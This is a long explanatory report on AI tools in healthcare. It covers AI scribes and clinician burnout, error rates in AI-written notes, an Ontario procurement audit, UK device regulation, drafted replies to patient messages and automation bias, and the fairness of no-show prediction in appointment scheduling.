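In the UCLA trial, the groups using the AI scribes DAX and Nabla each improved by nearly 3 points more than the control group on a burnout and stress questionnaire scored from 10 to 50, though DAX saved no measurable time. The University of Wisconsin ran a smaller randomised trial that gave 66 clinicians a scribe at staggered dates, with those still waiting as the comparison. Scores for work exhaustion fell in that trial too.

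The simplest explanation is that correcting a draft is less tiring than composing a note, even when it takes nearly as long. A doctor without a scribe has to remember the details of several patients until there is time to write them down. In Hawaii, 79 clinicians rated the mental demand of writing notes at 12.3 out of 20 before the pilot and 6.6 after three months with a scribe. Yet according to the software's logs, the heaviest users saved only 13.6 minutes a day.

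Doctors with a scribe can also look at the patient instead of the screen. The Hawaiian clinicians rated their ability to give patients undivided attention at 4.1 out of 5, up from 3.5. Among those who used the scribe heavily, the share of patients who said the doctor definitely listened carefully rose only from 92.6% to 93.2%. That increase could be chance, but the share was already so high that it had little room to rise.

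A less flattering explanation is that people report feeling better when they are given a new tool. Doctors in these trials knew whether they had a scribe, and some of the UCLA control group had presumably hoped for one. Doctors are also poor judges of how much time the software saves. Before the Hawaiian pilot, 25 of the 79 clinicians said they spent at least eight hours a week on records outside clinic hours, and afterwards 6 did. But in the heavy users' logs, this work fell by less than four minutes a day, which could again be due to chance.

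The relief may still be real. Exhaustion is a feeling, so asking people about it is a reasonable way to measure it, even if their estimates of time saved are unreliable. But the effect is less settled than the headlines suggest. In Hawaii, the number of clinicians reporting burnout fell from 47 to 40, too small a change to rule out chance, and the UCLA team wants larger trials to confirm its result. The relief might also shrink if hospitals fill the saved time with more appointments.

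### How often the notes are wrong

A low error rate per sentence can still mean errors in many notes. *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs* (Pimenta et al., 2025) reports a study in which 50 doctors checked 12,999 sentences of AI-written notes. They found inventions in 1.47% of those sentences, and the notes left out 3.45% of the sentences in the transcripts. If each note had 30 sentences and the inventions fell at random, about 36% of notes would contain at least one. The true share is probably lower, because errors tend to cluster in difficult consultations. Pimenta works for Tortus, a company that sells an AI note-taker.

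Fox and colleagues found at least one verified failure in 31.3% of notes. An AI model searched every note and proposed 13,678 errors, of which 5,898 seemed important enough to check. Two models from different companies then tried to refute each of these, and a third settled disagreements, which left 618 errors. Fox and colleagues graded 476 of them as critical, meaning they could plausibly change a patient's treatment or safety. Without invented names and dates, the share of notes with a failure drops to 24.8%. A scribe connected to the hospital's records would often have those details already.

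Two doctors checked samples of the surviving errors. One judged 20 of 21 to be genuine, and the other 12 of 12. But they also accepted all 13 of the rejected errors mixed into the samples, which makes these results less reassuring. The doctors may have been right every time, or they may have tended to agree with any error they were shown.

The error count also depends on how strict the checking model is told to be. Fox and colleagues rechecked a fifth of the notes, changing only the instruction to that model. It confirmed 9.3% of the proposed errors under a strict instruction and 79.0% under a lenient one. Depending on the standard, between 28% and 97% of the sampled notes contained a failure. When a hospital compares one vendor's 5% with another's 20%, the difference may therefore come from how the errors were counted.

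In most earlier studies, which relied on people to find errors, omissions made up 54% to 86% of the errors. Fox and colleagues found that only 23% were omissions. Part of the gap must come from their method, since their checkers excluded many omissions as immaterial or documented elsewhere in the note. They found omissions in 15% of notes, close to the 18% in a study where physicians reviewed their own AI-drafted notes.

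It is less clear whether doctors' own notes are better. *Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes*, a study by the scribe company Suki, compared notes on 97 visits. Reviewers found invented information in 31% of the AI notes and 20% of the doctors' notes. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of notes from an outpatient clinic. The AI notes scored higher overall, 37.1 against 34.6 out of 40, mainly because they were more thorough and better organised, though they scored slightly lower for accuracy. A larger comparison cited by Fox and colleagues, with 11 scribes and 18 human note-takers, rated the AI notes lower on every measure. Doctors probably take more care over a note for a study than over their twentieth of the day, so the comparison may be unfair to the software.

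Few studies have looked for harm to patients. The UCLA physicians said clinically significant inaccuracies occurred "occasionally", most often omissions and wrong pronouns, and reported one mild safety event in about 15,000 visits with a scribe. This is good evidence against frequent, immediate harm, but weak evidence about delayed harm. For example, an allergy recorded by mistake has no effect until the patient needs the drug.

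### An official audit in Ontario

The purchasing agency for the Canadian province of Ontario tested AI scribes before approving them for doctors. It sent every bidder the same two simulated consultations and had medical professionals review the notes. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) examined the results for the 20 products that won approval. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor had prescribed. Nine invented content, including referrals to therapy, blood tests and a statement that the doctor had found no masses. Seventeen missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one of the two tests.

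The products won approval anyway because accuracy counted for 4% of the score, while a business presence in Ontario counted for 30%. Accuracy had no minimum score, so a product could have scored zero on it and still qualified. The vendors also produced the notes without reviewers watching, and only a signed promise barred them from running a recording several times and submitting the best result.

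Ontario's minister for procurement, Stephen Crawford, replied that doctors make the final decisions about prescribing and that the errors came up in testing, as CP24 (2026) reported. The agency approved the products even though testing had found the errors. The software did not require doctors to confirm that they had read the note, and the auditor recommended that it should.

The consultant Will Falk made a stronger objection, that the tests involved an older generation of software and newer products are better (Canadian Healthcare Technology, 2026). They probably are, but Fox and colleagues collected most of their notes in August 2026 and still found wrong drugs, invented examinations and missing diagnoses. The 2026 census is therefore a better guide to the scribes themselves than Ontario's figures, which are best read as evidence about how a government buys scribes.

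### One false diagnosis, followed through

*UK health service AI tool generated a set of false diagnoses* (Nolan, 2025) traced the case of a healthy London man in his mid-twenties. The software, Annie, summarises incoming documents for family doctors' practices. It does not listen to consultations, but its summaries enter the same record as notes from AI note-takers.

The man had gone to hospital with severe tonsillitis, but the summary filed around that time did not mention it. Instead, it listed chest pain, probable heart disease and type 2 diabetes, along with medicines and doses. It gave the hospital's address as 456 Care Road, Health City. A member of staff at the practice spotted the mistakes and began correcting them, but got distracted and accidentally saved the original version.

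He then received an invitation to a diabetic eye screening, presumably because of the false entry. He assumed the invitation was a clerical error. At a routine blood test the next day, a nurse asked about his diabetes, and they looked through the record and found the summary.

The error caused the patient little more than an evening's worry, but he was lucky that he was young, that he knew he did not have diabetes, and that a nurse happened to ask. Healthwatch England has heard from several patients who noticed errors their clinicians had missed, including one who recognised a false diagnosis because they worked in health care. An elderly patient with a dozen real conditions might not notice a false one, and a doctor treating an unconscious patient could not ask them about it.

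Matthew Noble, a doctor representing the NHS, called the mistake a one-off human error, and a person did save the wrong version. Another NHS worker told Nolan that such slips are fairly inevitable if the software produces summaries that bad. Both explanations can be true. Human review reduced the number of steps needed to correct the mistake, but it still depended on someone finishing a dull correction without interruption. Experiments on drafted messages show that reviewers often miss errors even when nothing interrupts them.

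### Notes that decide who gets help

Social workers in Britain use similar software, and their notes often lead directly to a decision. Suppose a social worker visits an older man at home and writes up the conversation. The note feeds into an assessment of his needs, which the council uses to decide what help he will get. If he says that he can wash himself on a good day and the summary reads "washes independently", the wording is close to what he said, but he could lose a carer's morning visit because of it. This apparently administrative task therefore shapes an evaluative decision about what he is entitled to.

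The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, published a study of AI note-takers in February 2026. According to CASCAIDr (2026), which advises people on social care law, the researchers interviewed 39 social workers and managers across 17 local authorities in England and Scotland. The charity CARE (2026) reports that the institute counted 85 local authorities using the tools, and that some official records contained false warnings that a person was having suicidal thoughts. Such a warning could lead to an unwanted intervention or affect how officials see a parent.

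Social workers mostly liked the software. In *Scribe and prejudice?*, written for the institute, Parker (2026) thinks it could give them considerably more time with the people in their care if they review its output properly. That condition is hard to meet. The Probation Institute's *Scribe and Prejudice* quotes the finding that social workers take full responsibility for the tools but differ widely in how reliable they think the tools are. How carefully a person's file is checked may therefore depend on which social worker visited. Local Government Lawyer's *AI transcription tools in social work introducing new risks* adds that the institute called current approaches to evaluation "limited and light-touch".

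Thirty-nine interviews can't show how often the errors occur or how many people lose support because of them. Error rates from medical consultations wouldn't transfer easily either, because a home visit is longer and less structured, and the social worker sees many things that nobody mentions.

### When a scribe counts as a medical device

Regulators mostly decide whether the maker of an AI note-taker must meet the safety rules for medical devices based on what the software is for, rather than whether its notes affect a patient's care.

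In April 2025, NHS England told hospitals and doctors to use only scribes registered as Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk class, and the Ontario auditor held this up as an example to follow. The UK's position changed in July 2026, when *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) set out a narrower view. It was published by the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the UK's medical device regulator, which judges a product by its intended purpose, as stated in the maker's instructions, labels and advertising. The MHRA's examples include the following:

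| What the product does | Medical device in Great Britain? |
|---|---|
| Transcribes the consultation | No |
| Summarises it for the clinician to check | No |
| Suggests codes for conditions mentioned aloud | No |
| Drafts a discharge letter from the notes and the patient's record | No |
| Summarises, and the maker advertises that it guides diagnosis | Yes |
| Summarises, and offers suggested diagnoses or treatments | Yes |
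| Files notes without review and orders tests itself | Yes |

The summarising product appears twice with opposite answers, and the only difference is how it is advertised. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* objects that similar technologies may therefore face different rules because of their marketing, regardless of what they do in a clinic. It also raises the concern that responsibility will fall on individual doctors and hospitals. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports a related complaint that doctors must now judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess.

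The MHRA has a reasonable case for not classing software that only transcribes consultations as a medical device. It does not regulate software that reproduces a medical textbook, though doctors use textbooks to make diagnoses, and a record of what two people said is arguably no more diagnostic than a textbook. A definition that covered everything that informs a doctor would also include ordinary equipment such as telephones.

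But the comparison with a textbook works only if the scribe records what was said. Nine of Ontario's 20 products invented steps in a treatment plan or other clinical content. The MHRA states that unintended outputs do not by themselves give a product a new purpose, although it expects makers to design against them. A scribe designed to suggest blood tests is therefore a medical device, but a scribe does not become one by suggesting a test by mistake. The mistaken suggestion may well be more dangerous, because the doctor has no reason to expect it and it reads like a record of the doctor's own plan.

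Class I status might not have helped much, since Annie had it when it falsely stated that the London man had diabetes. Makers generally register Class I devices themselves, and only Class IIa and above need outside certification. Before the new guidance, Brendan Delaney, a professor of medical informatics at Imperial College London, told Nolan that some companies were hurrying to obtain Class IIa because they ought to have it. In his view, software that manipulates the text instead of passively recording it has a medical purpose. In practice, leaving a scribe outside the device rules matters mainly once it is in use, because device makers must monitor their products and report serious incidents to the MHRA.

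In England, every digital product in the NHS has to meet clinical safety standards, whether or not it counts as a medical device. NHS England's *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (2026), a letter signed jointly with the MHRA, tells hospital boards to make sure that staff review the notes, that someone is accountable for errors, and that the hospital notices when an update adds functions that could make the product a medical device. The last of these may be the hardest, because vendors can change a product's functions quickly. NHS England also keeps a register of suppliers, but the suppliers certify themselves and NHS England checks little more than whether their paperwork is complete.

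In the United States, makers of scribes have generally treated plain note-writing as outside device law, like the administrative software that the 21st Century Cures Act excludes. Unlike the British guidance, the act also excludes some software that recommends a diagnosis or treatment to a clinician, if the clinician can independently review the basis for the recommendation. A scribe that suggests treatments and shows the basis for them might therefore be a device in Britain but not in the United States.

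Australia's regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration, takes a similar approach to Britain's. It does not count a scribe as a medical device if it only transcribes and drafts, but does if it proposes its own diagnosis or treatment. The University of Melbourne's *Clinicians are using AI scribes, but what happens to your medical data?* points out that this distinction is hard to apply because many scribes interpret a conversation according to what a medical professional would be likely to say. Advice to stop smoking, for example, might be recorded as advice to avoid house fires. That error is clearly not a proposed treatment, but if a scribe filled in a plausible drug in the same way, it would be much harder to tell whether it had recorded a treatment or proposed one.

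England's Health Services Safety Investigations Body, which examines risks to patients, announced an investigation into AI scribes on 6 August 2026, according to the law firm Mills & Reeve. The investigation began eight days after the MHRA confirmed that most of the basic products are not medical devices.

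## Drafted replies to patients' messages

Regulators leave most AI scribes outside the medical device rules partly because they expect a clinician to read and correct each draft. Drafted replies to patients' messages test that expectation well, because the clinician's whole task is to read a short text and decide whether to send it. Olsen (2026) reports in *Patient messages to providers have skyrocketed, study finds* that patients wrote 153% more messages in 2025 than in 2020. Office visits rose too, so the messages do not seem to be replacing appointments.

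### From message to draft

Patients write through a portal, a website or app connected to the electronic health record. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, describe how drafting worked at a Dutch university hospital in Groningen, which uses records software from the US company Epic:

1. A language model sorted each message into one of four categories: general, results, medications or paperwork.
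2. The software combined the instructions for that category with the message and selected facts from the patient's chart, such as age, allergies, medicines and future appointments.
3. A second, stronger model wrote a draft.
4. The clinician saw the message and the draft, and chose to start from the draft or from a blank reply.

A clinician who started from the draft could edit it, delete it or leave it unchanged. The software could not send a draft to the patient itself, so a clinician always had to open it first, but did not necessarily read it closely.

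A patient might write, "Could you move my Thursday appointment to next week and renew my blood pressure tablets? I've been light-headed since the dose went up, so I'd rather not drive." Both requests are clerical, and the patient mentions the symptom only as the reason for one of them. A plausible draft would offer new dates, confirm that the practice will renew the tablets and wish the patient well. Every sentence could be correct, but the new dose may have pushed the patient's blood pressure too low, and sending the draft would prolong the treatment and delay the visit at which a doctor might notice. A nurse would ask whether the patient had fainted or fallen, and might bring the appointment forward.

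In *How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?*, Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues (2026) started from 146,000 exchanges at a large US hospital. They worked with 13 doctors and nurses to sort what clinicians write into eight themes, including logistics, questions about symptoms, and what to do if things get worse. Language models drafted text for some themes well but struggled to ask patients for more information.

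In a real case from Groningen, a patient had evidently asked when to send in a stool sample after a norovirus infection, which called for a small clinical decision. The draft recommended waiting until the virus had cleared, which could take three weeks. The doctor advised waiting four weeks and explained that a high result might lead to further tests.

### What clinicians do with the drafts

The first US pilots appeared in 2024. *Artificial Intelligence–Generated Draft Replies to Patient Inbox Messages* reports that clinicians at Stanford used 20% of the drafts over five weeks. They reported less workload and exhaustion, but the study found no change in the time they spent reading or writing. *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians' Electronic Communication* reports that doctors at the University of California San Diego spent longer reading, saved no time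 on replying and sent longer messages.

Studies published since then have mostly found more use but little time saved. The Groningen clinicians started 58% of their 919 replies from the draft, but in more than half of those they kept less than a tenth of its wording, so only about a quarter of all replies used much of the software's text. Those replies took a median of 153 seconds, against 157 for replies written from scratch. Clinicians wrote them faster, in 74 seconds instead of 88, but spent 53 seconds reading first instead of 34, because they had to read a draft as well as a message.

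Time savings also depend on who is replying. *An AI-Powered Strategy for Managing Patient Messaging Load and Reducing Burnout* (2025) followed 323 staff in 13 specialties, who used 38% of the drafts. Support staff saved 23 seconds per message, and clinicians saved 3. Support staff probably gained more because more of their messages are routine. They are also less likely to know that light-headedness after a dose increase matters.

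*Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) studied 75 staff of a New York health system, who used 19.4% of the drafts. The software also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to look through. Drafts shortened turnaround by 6.76%. NYU Tandon's *AI-drafted patient portal messages save 7% on response times* puts the saving at about 20 seconds a message and warns that reviewing drafts may cancel it out.

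Results from 2026 are also modest. Overton (2026), in *AI-drafted responses to patient messages linked to faster reply times*, summarises a study in which clinicians took longer to reply after adopting the tool, although they replied faster when they used it. Their after-hours work did not fall. The replies written with the tool may have been faster only because clinicians used it for easier messages, which they would have answered quickly anyway.

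Cheng (2026), in *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients*, reports that corrections to clinical interpretation took doctors the longest per message, but corrections about scheduling were so frequent that they took the most time in total. Scheduling is clerical content, which the software might seem best suited to write.

Most of these pilots used GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Seegmiller and colleagues also tested newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They counted what a clinician would have to add to or delete from a draft to match an expert's reply. The best models cut this editing by 25% to 26%, according to JUCM, an urgent care journal. Some of the remaining edits would be matters of taste, since two doctors rarely write the same reply.

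### What unedited drafts would have done

In a 2024 study in *The Lancet Digital Health*, GPT-4 answered 100 invented messages from cancer patients, and six radiation oncologists judged the answers. Becker's Hospital Review's *Mass General Brigham* reports that the doctors considered 82.1% of the drafts safe and 58.3% fit to send without editing. They thought that, without editing, 7.1% would put the patient's safety at risk and 0.6% could lead to death. At that rate, a doctor who answers 20 messages a day would see a dangerous draft on most days.

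Mistakes in replies about cancer treatment are more dangerous than most, and current models should make fewer of them than GPT-4 did. But the study also found that the drafts offered more education and less direct action than the doctors' own replies, as Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025) note in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses*. A draft can have this problem without containing a false sentence, for example if it explains the possible causes of chest pain at length when the patient should go to hospital now.

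### Why reviewers miss errors

Psychologists first described automation bias in aviation, where crews sometimes trusted an automated system over their own instruments. The bias can lead people to accept a wrong suggestion, or to overlook a problem because the system did not flag it.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews experiments on both forms. In one, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first 10 suggestions correct to build trust, then made 12 of the other 40 wrong.

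| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half of the wrongly labelled mammograms right. The experiment probably overstates the problem in practice, because real products are wrong much less often and no patient depended on the readings. A second, smaller experiment tested the other form of the bias. Ten breast-screening readers found 71% of a set of cancers without software, but only 39% when they used software that had missed them. The draft reply to the light-headed patient poses the same danger, because it leaves out the symptom but contains no false statement to notice.

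Doctors trained to use AI critically can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan with 44 doctors who had completed 20 hours of such training. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Doctors given only sound suggestions scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, while those given planted errors in three of the cases scored 73.3%. If both groups did equally well on the three cases without planted errors, the drop on the other three was about 23 percentage points. Because all the doctors had been trained, the trial can't show whether untrained doctors would have done worse.

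With drafted replies, the bias can look like ordinary tolerance. In *Editing with AI*, Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025) asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer 144 common questions about cataract surgery, sometimes unaided and sometimes by editing a draft from GPT-4o. The surgeons edited only 34 of the 144 drafts. One left in advice to wait a week before washing the hair, although he would have recommended two weeks, because the draft was "not completely wrong". Another worried that the drafts were changing how doctors think. The paper also cites a 2025 simulation by Joshua Biro and colleagues in *npj Digital Medicine* as evidence that doctors rely too much on drafts. Primary care doctors let through some of the errors that had been planted in the drafts they used to answer messages.

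People also defer to each other. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice misled doctors about equally whether they believed it came from an AI or from a human expert. A senior doctor who signs replies drafted by a nurse may be no more careful than one who signs replies drafted by software. But a nurse who read the message about the blood pressure tablets would probably have asked about the dizziness before drafting a reply.

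### Why review weakens as drafts improve

If one draft in five contains an error, a clinician who answers 20 messages a day meets about four errors a day and has good reason to keep reading carefully. If the rate falls to one in 200, the clinician meets an error about once every ten working days. Careful reading then rarely catches an error on any given day, while skimming saves time on every message.

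In Sharma and colleagues' study, the time saved depended closely on light review. Surgeons took 52 seconds on average to write a reply and 28 to handle a draft. But the drafts they edited took 50 seconds, so nearly all the saving came from drafts they left unchanged. Those took about 21 seconds each, enough to read some 60 words and think about them briefly.

The errors that remain may also be harder to see, because a clinician who judges drafts by how thorough and kind they sound will trust a better-written one more than its accuracy justifies. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) compared Epic's drafts with those of two models run by the hospital, using 51 messages. Clinicians preferred the hospital's models mainly because their drafts were more complete and empathetic, while the differences in correctness were smaller.

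Patients can receive fewer wrong replies even when review gets weaker, if the drafts improve enough. Suppose that 10% of drafts contain an error and reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so 2% of replies go out wrong. If a better model reduces the share of drafts with errors to 1%, and reviewers stop paying attention and catch only 30% of the errors, 0.7% of replies go out wrong. If the errors are equally serious, a tenfold reduction in faulty drafts can increase the number of wrong replies only if reviewers used to miss fewer than one error in ten, and the experiments suggest that they miss many more.

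When review of AI drafts weakens, it causes problems for anyone who treats it as a fixed safeguard. California, for example, lets health providers omit the notice that AI wrote a message if a licensed clinician has reviewed it. Hospitals also can't easily tell how good their review is. *Beyond accuracy and time saved* (Wang and Wang, 2026) points out that a low editing rate could mean that the drafts are good, that staff review them superficially, or that automation bias is at work. It recommends random audits of the finished work, with extra audits where the risk is higher. Auditors have to start from the patient's message, because the reply alone would not reveal a missed symptom.

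### Ways to make review work better

The best direct evidence comes from a trial with 72 doctors, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026). All the doctors received suggestions from ChatGPT-5.1 on six cases, with planted errors in three. Half of them also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on a standard test, and each suggestion came with a score and a traffic light based on ratings from three models from other families. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher on diagnostic reasoning than the other half, although the true gain could plausibly be anywhere from 1.4 to 13.9 points.

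That is roughly half of the 14-point loss (after statistical adjustment) in the earlier Pakistani trial, but the two trials used different models, so the comparison is loose. The method may also work less well on natural errors than on the ones the researchers planted, which other models could often recognise. If a model errs because the chart lacks a fact, or because it mistakes a message for a clerical one, the other models may well make the same mistake and the light will be green.

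*Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025) proposes a related safeguard: a second AI looks up local context and checks each draft for errors. Omissions are hard to catch in messages too, because a busy clinician would have to run through a checklist without being prompted. Software could supply the checklist, for instance by asking whether the message mentions a new symptom.

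Sharma et al. found that surgeons changed 35% of the drafts when they had to tell the software what to change, compared with 24% when they could edit the text directly. Colleagues who rated the answers without knowing how they were produced considered the answers revised through instructions less harmful. The extra changes increased the average time per answer from 28 to 46 seconds. The software also misread some instructions, and once deleted the second sentence when the surgeon had asked it to remove the third.

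AI helps people most reliably when they can check its output at a glance. In a Swedish trial of breast screening with more than 100,000 women, AI support raised the number of cancers found from 5.0 to 6.4 per 1,000 and cut the radiologists' reading work by 44%. Sánchez suggests that this works because a radiologist can quickly inspect the spot that the software marks, whereas checking a fluent conclusion takes nearly as much reasoning as reaching one. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, but it points to a different design for patient messages. Software could highlight a phrase such as "light-headed since the dose went up" and leave the nurse to write the reply. The drawback, found in the eye-tracking experiment, is that the nurse may look less carefully when the software highlights nothing.

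Explaining the AI's reasoning to reviewers has been less effective. Sánchez warns that a persuasive explanation can make people trust an answer more without helping them tell whether it is right.

### Drafted replies against unaided ones

The strongest argument for drafting is that doctors' own replies are not very good. Sharma and colleagues had other surgeons rate the answers without knowing how they were written. Of the unaided answers, 14 received harmful ratings, compared with 7 of those written by editing drafts and 5 of those written by instructing the software. The drafted answers were also more accurate and more complete, even though the surgeons editing them let some weaker advice through. They did correct some bad errors, such as a draft that denied that needles go into the eye during surgery.

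The difference is partly due to effort. Unaided answers averaged 90 characters and drafted ones more than 335, and a very short answer is easy to mark as incomplete. The surgeons thought patients prefer short answers. Small, Wiesenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model–Based Responses to Patients' In-Basket Messages*, found a similar trade-off when 16 primary care doctors rated replies: the AI's were about as good as human ones and more empathetic, but harder to read, which could cause problems for patients with low literacy.

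Patients seem to like the drafts. Hu and colleagues describe a survey of 1,455 members of a patient advisory committee, who preferred AI replies to doctors' but were slightly less satisfied when told that AI was involved. Satisfaction is a poor guide to safety here, because the light-headed patient would probably have been pleased with a friendly reply and a new appointment.

The Indian comparison covers general questions, such as whether a patient may swim after surgery, and the surgeons had no patient charts to consult. It therefore supports drafting replies to questions with standard answers. For messages that depend on a patient's history, Sharma and colleagues suggest that nurses or counsellors check the drafts first and pass risky or unclear ones to a doctor. That would spare doctors much of the reading, as long as the nurse reads the patient's message before the draft.

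## Software that predicts who will miss an appointment

Clinics call missed appointments no-shows. *Prediction without intervention* (Flagel, 2026) puts the worldwide average at about 23% of appointments, ranging from 13% in Oceania to 43% in Africa. The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) loses about 250,000 slots a year to no-shows, according to *Root of Some Health Disparities May be Buried in Technology* (Mace, 2021). Over half of US hospitals now use AI in scheduling, partly to predict who won't come.

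### How a clinic predicts absence

A model that predicts no-shows learns from past appointments. In *From prediction to practice*, McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues (2026) built one for two MRI scanners at the University Hospital of Zurich. They first had to work out from the booking system's log which scans had gone ahead. Their first attempt agreed with hand-checked records only 59% of the time, but after repairs it agreed 99.7% of the time. They counted anyone who gave less than two days' notice as a no-show, because the hospital could rarely refill such a slot.

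That left 38,141 appointments, of which patients had missed 16.6%. The model received 14 facts about each one. Some described the booking, such as the hour, the type of scan, the reason for it and how far ahead the hospital had booked it. The others were the patient's age, sex, marital status, occupation, distance from the hospital, and share of earlier appointments missed. The researchers trained the model on 80% of the appointments and tested it on the rest.

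The usual measure of accuracy is the chance that the model ranks a random no-show above a random patient who came. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1. The Zurich model scored 0.65. Of the ten patients it ranked most likely to miss an appointment each week, nearly four did, compared with fewer than two of ten patients chosen at random.

Past absence was one of the strongest predictors. *Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows*, a 2026 analysis of 17,614 appointments at a joint replacement clinic, found that patients who had missed their last visit had 3.6 times the odds of missing the next. Another strong predictor in Zurich was a missing reason for the scan. Staff left that field blank for about 14% of bookings in the early years but only 5% to 6% by 2023, so it became a weaker predictor. The model's score fell to 0.61 on new appointments.

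Commercial models are no better. More than 142 health care organisations use the one from Epic, the records company. *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* (Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues, 2025) tested its first version on 92,457 patients in north Texas, where it scored 0.58. *A global log for medical AI* (2025) reports that Epic's model scored 0.646 at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York and did worse during storms and heat waves. These predictions are weak for any one person, but over thousands of bookings they can still show a clinic where the gaps are likely to be.

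### Two patients in one slot

Clinics can fill the gaps by double-booking, giving two patients the same slot in the hope that only one comes. An older study of US veterans' clinics, *Preventing patient absenteeism*, estimated that booking extra patients according to predicted attendance could raise the use of clinic capacity from 62% to 97%, and that the clinics would rarely overflow. More patients, including poorer ones, would see a doctor sooner.

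A second program uses each patient's predicted chance of coming to build the schedule. It looks for the schedule with the lowest cost, where

schedule cost = (weight × patients' waiting time) + (weight × doctor's idle time) + (weight × doctor's overtime)

This example borrows its layout from *Ethical Redress of Racial Inequities in AI* (Shanklin, Samorani and colleagues, 2022), but the patients and probabilities are invented. A doctor has four half-hour slots between 9:00 and 11:00, and five patients want to come. Anna and Ben have salaried jobs, live nearby and each attend 90% of the time. Carl, Dora and Emil work hourly shifts and depend on two buses. Carl attends 60% of the time, and Dora and Emil each attend 50%. On average, 3.4 of the five will come, so booking all five is reasonable.

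The clinic sees Anna at 9:00, double-books Dora and Emil at 9:30, and gives Carl 10:00 and Ben 10:30. Suppose everyone who comes is on time and every visit takes exactly 30 minutes.

- If Dora comes, there is a 50% chance that Emil does too, and then a 50% chance that she is the one who waits. Her expected wait is 0.5 × 0.5 × 30 = 7.5 minutes, and so is Emil's.
- Carl waits if both Dora and Emil came, so his expected wait is 0.5 × 0.5 × 30 = 7.5 minutes.
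- Ben waits only if Dora, Emil and Carl all came: 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.6 × 30 = 4.5 minutes.
- Anna never waits.

Giving the shared slot to the two patients most likely to miss their appointments is efficient. If Anna and Ben shared it instead, and Dora and Emil took the single slots at 9:00 and 10:30, total expected waiting would rise from 16 minutes to 46. The doctor would also have more idle time and overtime.

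Yet the three poorer patients wait 7.5 minutes on average when they come, while Anna and Ben wait 2.25. Nobody at the clinic decided this, and the program doesn't need data on anyone's income to produce the gap, because past attendance already reflects the shifts and the buses. Patients like Dora also do this waiting on the days they turn up, not on the days they miss.

A clinic could narrow the gap by swapping Anna and Carl:

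| Patient | Chance of coming | Original slot | Expected wait if they come | Slot after swap | Expected wait if they come |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | 9:00 | 0 min | 10:00 | 7.5 min |
| Dora | 50% | 9:30 | 7.5 min | 9:30 | 7.5 min |
| Emil | 50% | 9:30 | 7.5 min | 9:30 | 7.5 min |
| Carl | 60% | 10:00 | 7.5 min | 9:00 | 0 min |
| Ben | 90% | 10:30 | 4.5 min | 10:30 | 6.8 min |

The poorer patients now wait 4.7 minutes on average, and the other two wait 7.1. Total waiting rises from 16 minutes to 20, and expected overtime from 4 minutes to 6. These increases are small, but a program designed only to minimize waiting and overtime will never make the swap.

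Actual attendance also differs by insurance and race. At one US heart clinic, patients with Medicaid, public insurance for people on low incomes, missed 33.5% of visits, while those with Blue Cross, a private insurer, missed 18.9%. Black patients missed 33.0% and white patients 24.4%, according to *No-Show Rates in a Cardiology Clinic During the COVID-19 Pandemic*.

### Longer waits for Black patients

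Samorani, Harris and colleagues studied this effect in *Overbooked and Overlooked* (2019), using data from a large specialty clinic. About 60% of its patients were white and 30% Black, according to Healthcare Brew's *Black patients wait longer to see their doc when this scheduling algorithm* (2023), and the Black patients were more likely to miss visits. Standard scheduling methods made the clinic's Black patients wait about 30% longer than the others.

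The 30% comes from schedules that the researchers computed, not from measured waits in that clinic. It is also relative, so if other patients wait ten minutes on average, Black patients wait thirteen. The difference is a small burden on a single visit, but an average of thirteen minutes can include many visits with no wait and some with a half-hour wait, which matters to someone who has to get back to a shift. Shanklin and colleagues also worry about a feedback loop, in which patients who have bad experiences become less willing to seek care.

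The researchers tried four remedies. The first two changed the prediction and the others changed what the scheduling program tries to minimise.

| Remedy | Extra waiting for Black patients | Loss of schedule quality |
|---|---|---|
| None (standard method) | about 30% | none |
| Give every patient the same probability | none | 14% |
| Remove social and economic data from the prediction | 10% | 4% |
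| Minimise the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | no significant gap | 1% |

Removing data such as postcode, marital status and employment made the predictions less accurate and left a 10% gap, because a patient's record of missed visits still correlates with race. The last remedy keeps the predictions but changes the scheduling objective. The program counts only the waiting of the group expected to wait longest, instead of everyone's, which favors giving that group better slots.

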